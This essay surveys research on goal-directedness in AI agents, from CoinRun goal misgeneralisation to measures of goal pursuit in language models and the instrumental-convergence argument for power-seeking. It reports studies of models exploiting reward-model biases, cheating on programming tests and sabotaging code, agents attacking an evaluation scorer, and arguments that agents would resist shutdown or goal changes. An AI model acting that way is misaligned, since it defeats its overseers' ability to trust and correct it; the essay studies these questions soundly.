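The post compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. They make the same moves, but only the first would play sensibly if the rules changed. The post's author thinks this resembles the difference between the two kinds of learning. A commenter objects that strong model-free systems also seem goal-directed, such as OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. The commenter thinks goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Another example in the discussion is a program that escapes simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall. It seems to be trying to get out, but it contains no model of a maze.

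Some methods fall between the two categories. *The Successor Representation as a model of behavioural flexibility* studies an agent that learns, by a model-free rule, to predict how often it will reach each state. The agent stores the value of each state separately from these predictions. At the lever, it would store that a press leads to one pellet. If the pellet became worthless, the agent would value pressing at 0 and pass the psychologists' test. But if somebody disconnected the lever without letting the agent try it, the agent would still predict a pellet, because it learns these predictions from its own experience.

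It's also unclear whether habits are model-free in this sense. Psychologists traditionally explained a habit as a link between a situation and a movement, with no estimate of the movement's value, whereas a model-free agent estimates how much reward to expect. Other habits might be sequences of actions that a person chooses as a whole. Someone may plan to drive home and then make the familiar turns without reconsidering each one, so a change halfway does not affect what she does. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* presents evidence that people use both model-free learning and planning with whole sequences, and concludes that "habits" probably include several strategies.

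In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) argue that a more basic problem is the lack of a positive definition of habit. Psychologists have counted behaviour as habitual when it does not respond to a change in its consequences, but stress and brain disease can also make behaviour unresponsive. A rat might press a lever for spoiled food out of habit, or because it has failed to connect its illness with the food.

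The definition also rules out habits that serve a goal. *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* objects that tying one's shoelaces is both habitual and goal-directed. *Instrumental Actions* argues that habits exist because they repeatedly bring about rewarding outcomes, so a habitual action also happens in order to bring about those outcomes. Despite these objections, the experiments do measure how flexible an animal's behaviour is. But it is misleading to say that an overtrained rat has no goal, unless one adds that "goal" here means an outcome whose present value affects what the rat does.

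### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The rest of the level varied, so the network could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated this training with 100,000 levels.

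The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It ran past the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. *CoinRun* suggests that this small difference might come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

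The rewards in training could not have favoured "get the coin" over "go right", because in every training level the character touches the coin at the same moment it reaches the right-hand end. If the designers had given the reward of 10 for reaching the end instead, the agent would have received the same rewards at the same steps. The learning algorithm adjusts the network using only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so with the same random choices it would have produced exactly the same network. When the coin is somewhere else, whether the agent heads for the coin or the right-hand end depends on what this kind of network learns most easily.

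The problem becomes less common when some training levels separate the two. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and a larger share of such levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in or near the upper right corner. The agent still used the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. *CoinRun* describes another remedy, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information and, according to the paper, went for the coin. That agent had an advantage over Langosco and colleagues' original one,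 which first saw a moved coin in the test.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent learned the right goal if the designers wanted it to reach yellow objects and the wrong one if they wanted it to reach lines, though its training and behaviour are the same in both cases.

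In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth looking for another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Like the overtrained rats, it continued a behavior that had once led to reward but was no longer useful.

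### What counts as the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call these failures "goal misgeneralisation". They distinguish them from failures in which an agent loses the ability to do anything sensible and, for example, keeps running into the first wall.

The contrast depends on being able to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal before knowing which goal. Almost any behaviour would maximise some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour, so finding such a function does not show that the agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare whether the agent's path is better explained by an agent trying to maximise one of a range of plausible rewards or by a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. They count the case as goal misgeneralisation if the path is more probable on the first explanation and the agent gets little of the intended reward.

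Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation on a small grid. A policy that always went to the goal square's old position, even after the square had moved, had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The result depends on which rewards one considers plausible beforehand, and they admit that this is hard to decide and that the calculation is impractical for complex environments. They did not attempt it for CoinRun, but instead proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour and then looked for evidence against the alternatives.

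The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. It had two parts, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates the return from each state and helps train the actor. The critic gave the highest values to states near the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its values. The researchers then let the character walk through the wall. The actor went through and continued to the right all 114 times, whereas it would have stopped at the wall or come back if it had been pursuing what the critic valued.

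This is good evidence that the actor's behaviour fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". It also makes the whole agent's goal harder to identify, because the critic's values fit the wall, the actor's moves fit going right, and the reward was for the coin. Langosco and colleagues give priority to what the agent does. On that view, an agent can have a goal without representing it, so the CoinRun agent would not need anything like the goal embeddings that Colas and colleagues require.

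The CoinRun agent would also fail the psychologists' test. After training, its policy takes only the screen as input, so if the designers lowered the reward for the coin to 0, the agent would play exactly as before. Psychologists would call this a habit. Langosco and colleagues attribute a goal to the agent because it can reach the end of levels it has never seen, which shows flexibility in how it reaches an outcome. The psychologists instead test whether behavior changes when the outcome's value does.

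### Reward in training and as a goal

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that trained agents do not generally try to get reward. The training algorithm uses rewards to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. This does not guarantee that the agent will think about reward or want it. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI system for putting rubbish in a bin, which strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the system later finds out about the button, it need not want to press it, because training has not strengthened any thoughts about the button.

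The CoinRun agent fits Turner's description. The reward shaped its behaviour, but the agent learned to go right. On Turner's view, calling the reward the agent's goal confuses the process that produced the agent with what the agent is trying to do.

One reply is that some agents do choose actions by predicting their rewards. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes R-Max, a model-based algorithm that keeps a table of the reward it expects in each state. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence, so it uses reward to choose actions as well as to learn. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for model-free agents, which can act without predicting reward.

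*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) gives a different reason to expect agents to aim at reward. People sometimes reward an answer that only looks good. When they do, an agent that aims at reward will score higher than one that aims at what those people wanted, so training will favour aiming at reward. The CoinRun results partly support this, because a few levels in which going right did not earn reward were enough to change what the agent learned. But those levels only favoured "get the coin" over "go right", not "get reward" over "get the coin". To separate "get reward" from "get the coin", training would need cases where the agent could get reward without the coin, and the agent would have to discover them.

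The CoinRun agent could only play a simple game, but researchers have since studied what language models learn from reward. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. A language model can therefore learn to aim at whatever it has learned will score well, though this experiment doesn't show how often that happens when nobody intends it.

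In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming problems where the models could pass the tests by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. What the models learned therefore depended on the instructions as well as the reward.

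The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 seem closer to Cotra's prediction, since METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. But the scorer was part of an evaluation, so they may not have been interested in the reward they received during training. They may have learned to look for whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

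Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems are agents with goals, and that this depends on how they came to behave as they do. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts if it has learned to respond to some feature of its environment because its internal states track that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a neural network that learned to label photographs, although it does not seem to be pursuing a goal when it labels a photograph of a panda.

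Butlin solves this by requiring that the learning be sensitive to the consequences of outputs. AlexNet learned by comparing each label it produced with the correct one, and its labels had no effect on which photograph came next. A reinforcement learning agent's actions change the situations it meets, and it can learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because that action makes a later reward possible. Suppose a program has to press a lever and then pull a chain to get a pellet worth 1. It first learns a value near 1 for pulling the chain. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it then learns a value near 0.9 for pressing the lever, which gives no reward itself. The program presses the lever because doing so has led to reward, and for Butlin this kind of explanation justifies saying that the program has a goal.

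The requirement excludes some systems that behave in the same way. If engineers trained a network to copy the program's moves from a list of correct answers, the copy would press the lever and pull the chain, but it would not be an agent, because its learning did not depend on the moves' results. Butlin also excludes most programs for problems where actions affect only the immediate reward. A program that learned only the value of pressing a lever for food would therefore probably not count, although adding the chain would make it an agent. He wrote in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. A language model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could meet his condition.

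One can object that two systems with the same policy will do the same things in every situation, so a difference in their histories doesn't help predict what they do. Butlin accepts that they may behave alike, but he is asking what explains their behaviour and by what standard they succeed or fail. For the same reason, he holds that an agent still has goals after it stops learning.

Butlin adds that his account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed instead of habitual. So an overtrained rat can have a goal in his sense even though its pressing fails the psychologists' test. His account also differs from Langosco and colleagues' on CoinRun. The agent's moves persisted because they led to greater reward, so on Butlin's account it fails by the standard set in training when it runs past a coin. On Langosco and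 colleagues' account, the same run succeeds at a goal that the agent's designers did not intend.

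## A language model in a grid and the measurement of goals

Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue, because that agent could not take instructions. With a language model, researchers can state the goal in words, then ask how far the model pursues it and whether anything inside the model corresponds to it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both questions with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that researchers can run and inspect themselves. They gave it a grid as text, with one symbol per square, and told it to reach the goal square. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move.

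The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and one of six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each of these 30 combinations, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run once the model had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. Since a standard algorithm finds the shortest routes, they could check whether each move was optimal. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on an open floor to 66.6% in the mazes.

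The researchers then mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make the problem harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. If most of the original goals lay to the right, a model that had only learned to go right would have done much worse in the mirrored grids. But if the goals were spread evenly, such a bias could cancel out in the averages.

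### A key that opens nothing

In another version, a locked door blocks the way and the model has to fetch a key first. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. It can therefore pursue a subgoal when the goal requires one.

The researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. On an open floor, at most half of the possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square, so the key seems to attract the model. The attraction is weak, however, since fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal.

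A third version has two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passes over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs in grids with the key and 75.5% of runs in identical grids without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the routes are equally long, taking the one with the key does not conflict with the goal as a detour would.

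Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data, and that this association sometimes conflicts with its instructions. If the model approaches keys whether or not there is a door, opening a door is not its purpose under Anscombe's condition.

The researchers also hid the squares that the model had not yet come near. In these grids, the model retraced its path and headed for known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the models lacked the ability to find the goal or were not properly pursuing it.

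### Dennett's stance and a mouse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer is justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as having beliefs and goals, works out what it would be rational for it to do, and predicts that it will do that. Levine thinks the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, and points out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

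The stance can predict behavior in some conditions and fail in others. An observer can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing it wants the room at 20°C. But if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as Levine imagines, it makes a cold room colder.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. The candidate goal is a utility function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

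They first work out what the mouse would do if it had this goal. Since it might pursue the goal more or less skilfully, they consider a range of policies. In each policy, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β represents the mouse's skill. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and if β is very large, it almost always goes to the cheese. Each policy is the most random of all those with the same average utility, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about the mouse beyond its goal and skill.

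The score compares the best prediction from this range with a random guess:

score = max over β of the average of ln q(a) − ln(1/n)

Here q(a) is the predicted probability of the action a that the mouse takes, and n is the number of actions available. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best choice of β is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8. The average of ln q(a) is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and a random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

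Multiplying the utilities by ten does not change the score, because a smaller β makes up for it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative, but researchers can give such scores a minus sign. When an agent makes several decisions, the scores add up, so a longer problem allows a higher total. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random.

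If researchers don't know what the agent might be pursuing, they can look for the utility function that best predicts its behaviour. They must restrict the search, as Langosco and colleagues did, because a function that rewards exactly what the agent does will always fit. For the mouse, they might allow only utility functions that depend on where it ends up. For a language model, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

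The measure also can't always distinguish means from ends. If getting the cheese depends only on where the mouse ends up, the mouse's score for reaching places is at least as high as its score for getting cheese. The measure's results also depend on which situations researchers observe. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" would receive the same score.

Levine describes another way to write down a goal, from theoretical neuroscience. The goal is a probability distribution over what the agent observes, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising. A creature whose distribution puts almost all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Taking logarithms turns such a distribution into utilities. If the mouse's distribution gives 0.9 to cheese and 0.1 to no cheese, the utilities are about −0.11 and −2.30,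 and the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19. In the full theory, the agent also values information for its own sake, so it might go somewhere to find out where the cheese is.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be half-hearted or may have a poor sense of smell, and it scores 0.19 in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

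GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average return, R₀ is the return from random choices, and R* is the return that the model would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one of their tasks, a model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the highest tower it can. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10%. To estimate R*, the researchers first ask the model only to measure a block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. If the simulated builder reaches 17 cm and the model reaches 16.5, the model scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow.

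Another task is to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third task, the model must also build the towers, while some of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. The fourth task combines all these demands. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the scores may not reflect what current models do.

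Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

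The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

These results would be misleading if the models failed because they could not combine the steps. Everitt and colleagues checked the written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A low score may also come from a competing goal. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which discourages repeated measurements. Similarly, a pupil who rushes her Latin translation because she is determined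 to leave by four would score badly on it.

### Absent cheese, narrower goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Because no route does better than any other, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every policy a score of 0 and can't distinguish searching for cheese from wandering about. But a mouse can look for cheese that isn't there, just as a man can search his house for keys he left at work.

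MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of 0 means only that there is no evidence of the goal in this grid. An experimenter can put cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does. She could also judge the mouse by its own beliefs, so that going left counts as pursuing cheese if it believes there is cheese on the left, but then she needs a way to find out what it believes.

Another objection is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. If she wins every match quickly and easily, her results fit all three. Similarly, a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop feeling hungry.

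One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments illustrates the difficulty. They placed an agent in a grid with between one and four goal squares and gave it the best policy for reaching any of them. As they added goal squares, the agent's score for the original goal fell, because more policies would have done well by chance. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

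An experimenter could block the nearest squares and see whether the agent goes to the others. Similarly, someone could offer the tennis player a choice between a safe narrow win and a risky large one. Such tests can distinguish any two goals that would lead to different actions in a situation the experimenter can create. They cannot rule out every alternative, because there are always more specific goals that nobody has thought to test.

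Rajcic and Søgaard's third objection concerns agents that influence each other. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from where the cheese seems to be. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse has to consider how the second reasons, which may depend on how the second expects the first to reason. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that causes run in one direction, without such loops. Game theory can handle the loops, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

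This shows that the calculation can be hard, but not that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. A researcher can also hold the second mouse's policy fixed, which makes it part of the first mouse's environment, and then calculate a score as before. The result may predict the first mouse's behavior poorly if the second mouse later changes its policy.

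Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system itself. But a measurement can be relative to something and still be objective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, and everyone who measures either speed correctly gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who uses the same candidate goal, grid and set of predicted policies will give the mouse in the example a score of 0.19. Two researchers who choose different candidate goals may get different scores without disagreeing about the mouse.

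This reply defends the measurement but doesn't establish which candidate is the mouse's goal. On Dennett's view, as Rajcic and Søgaard present it, several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make the assumptions clear. But they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations with other agents, for instance to see how persistent their behaviour is, instead of trying to detect goals. They admit that these simulations could become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents.

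### Beliefs and plans inside the model

Behaviour reveals an agent's goals only in combination with its beliefs. If a grid agent keeps stopping one cell to the left of the goal cell, it may want to be there, or it may want to reach the goal cell but be wrong about where that cell is. Levine reports that no one can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations fit the same behaviour equally well.

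If an agent's goal is known, its behaviour can reveal its beliefs. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general result of this kind, which Levine illustrates with an agent whose goal is to cure patients. Suppose treatment A works only on patients with a certain gene, and treatment B only on patients without it. An experimenter gradually raises the probability that a patient has the gene, and the agent switches from B to A at 40%. At that point it must consider the two treatments equally good. If it expects A to cure a proportion a of patients with the gene, and B a proportion b of patients without it, then 0.4a = 0.6b, so it expects A's cure rate to be 1.5 times B's in the patients each can treat.

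Arghal and colleagues looked for the grid model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates as it processes its input. They trained separate small networks, called probes, to use these activations and a square's coordinates to identify the square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or an open space.

The better probes identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly, while simpler, linear ones reached only about 39% on 11-by-11 grids. They rarely missed the goal, but they often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The probes recovered the walls less reliably. The model's activations therefore contain a rough map of the grid.

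The researchers next found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves suited this map. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is the kind of evidence about beliefs needed in the case of the absent cheese, but some errors in the decoded map seem to come from the probe, because the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the map. If a probe puts the goal in the wrong place, some mistaken moves will fit its map by chance. The moves fit better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

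Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. The best accuracy on the first move was 41.5% using activations recorded before the model reasoned in writing, and 66.5% using activations recorded afterward. Accuracy in reading the map from the activations fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning. Before the reasoning, the best probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, random guessing is easy to beat because an agent that has just moved up will often move up again.

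A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used the decoded map, the researchers moved the goal or the starting point in a grid, recorded the model's activations on the changed grid, and inserted them while the model was working on the original. Replacing the activations in one layer, at the positions where the probes read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing all the activations where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this is weak evidence that the decoded map guides its moves.

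Even if the map guides the model's moves, encoding the goal square's location is not the same as having the goal of reaching it, because a model instructed to avoid the square would also need to encode its location. To find a goal inside the model, researchers would have to find what makes it approach the square instead of avoiding it.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a search can work in general, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways internally. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They also trained a probe to identify from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect one probe to work on every system, but it matters less for Arghal and colleagues, whose probes only had to work on the activations of a single model.

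A goal might also depend partly on the world outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An animal also may not need to represent its goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked the animals' progress towards a goal, regardless of what the goal was.

### Whether language models want anything

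Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious search inside AI systems, using a "thought logging" system that would list their propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing that the goal is on the left or wanting to reach it. He is open to including attitudes that differ from human ones. He notes that even for people, we have only piecemeal methods for listing propositional attitudes, based largely on behaviour.

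Such a log would have to distinguish beliefs from desires. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one approach, which is to list what beliefs, desires and intentions each do and see which list an internal state fits. By this standard, a state that only carries information about the goal square would be a candidate for a belief. A desire to reach the square would have to make the model choose whatever actions it expects to lead there. The paper raises doubts about whether current tools for examining neural networks can support such conclusions.

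Interpretationists, who follow Dennett and Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition and apples don't. It requires no particular internal state, and a system can meet it without being conscious. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that language models can use new names to refer to new things. They argue that this behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models than by describing how the models work, which interpretationists should count as evidence that the models have them. Lederman and another philosopher, Simon Goldstein, have since written an "interpretationist guide" to what ChatGPT wants.

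In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, that it can't plausibly have them, and that its words are therefore meaningless. Someone who finds it obvious that a chatbot's sentences mean something can instead conclude that the model has these intentions or that meaning doesn't require them.

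In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both what is inside a model and how it is disposed to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Having a desire requires a disposition to act as well as the ability to represent the world.

Language models' dispositions are not always stable. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models play games in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Most models preferred equal shares, and Cook and colleagues estimate that the models disliked inequality more than people in experiments usually do. But the models kept more for themselves when the researchers hid the social context or directly altered the models' activations. A desire attributed to a model on the basis of one set of instructions may therefore not predict what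 it does under another. This doesn't show that the models want nothing, since different wording can change people's choices too.

An interpretationist can say that GPT-OSS-20B wanted to reach the goal square, because this predicts most of its moves. She could add that it also weakly wanted keys, if that predicts the remaining moves better. Someone who thinks desires are internal states would want evidence of a state that makes the model approach keys before attributing that desire to it, but the map probes tested only for the model's position, the goal, walls and open squares.

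## The claim that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

According to an influential argument about advanced AI, almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seek power, possibly at people's expense. The argument is meant to predict what agents will do when nobody knows their goals, whereas Arghal and colleagues needed thousands of runs to measure how well one model pursued the goal of reaching one square in a grid.

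The best-known versions of this argument come from Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). It relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI system's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Metal, electricity and money are useful to it. So is staying switched on, because it can't make paperclips once someone has turned it off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one.

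Most of this would still be true if the system's goal were to prove theorems or cure diseases. Bostrom generalises this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people.

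*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that the argument for catastrophic risk needs further premises. One is that developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing an agent, that they had trained out its tendency to seek power. Another is that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Even if many agents pursue some power, as people do when they work for a salary, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently.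 Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on this much stronger claim.

Whether we can infer that an agent will seek power from the fact that power is useful for its goals depends on what "goal" means. In ordinary English, Thorstad has many goals, and robbing a bank would serve some of them and damage others. In decision theory, a single utility function covers everything he cares about. If the money is worth 10 to him and the harm to others −100, the robbery is worth −90 and does not serve his goals. An agent that maximises expected utility will do whatever is most useful by this standard, so the inference is valid for that agent. But it is then harder to show that power is useful for most goals, because a goal can include scruples about how to get power.

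### Counting the reward functions that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for Markov decision processes. Suppose a robot in a corridor can either let someone switch it off permanently or enter a room, where it can stay at a desk or a window, or move freely between them. The robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters.

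There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three places, off, desk and window, with one reward to each. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and the robot should avoid being off in the other four. If there were 99 places to stay besides off, being off would be best in only one of every hundred assignments.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If an order makes being off the best, such as 3 for off, 1 for the desk and 2 for the window, swapping the rewards for off and the desk makes the desk the best. Different orders stay different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour staying on as favour being off. The two orders that give the window the highest reward also favour staying on, which makes a strict majority. The same reasoning works for any three different rewards. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for agents that discount later rewards,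 but these require symmetries that fewer environments have.

They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. They leave out the reward for the agent's current state and rescale the result. If each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The desk has a power of 2/3, because the robot can choose the better of two states and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

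Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and it need not be power over anyone. Tarsney, who uses a similar notion, imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend can get any pizza without reducing the others' power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

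### How likely each goal is

The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers usually try to choose good rewards. They add that designers may still find it hard to choose rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad argues that such counts are weak evidence of how any particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 possible orders, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks an AI system that learns its values from reasonably well-chosen training is in a similar position.

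The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 10 out of every 12 orders. If agents would therefore go there, engineers would have an easy way to retire them. But if agents would treat the ten states as much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and having only one off state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

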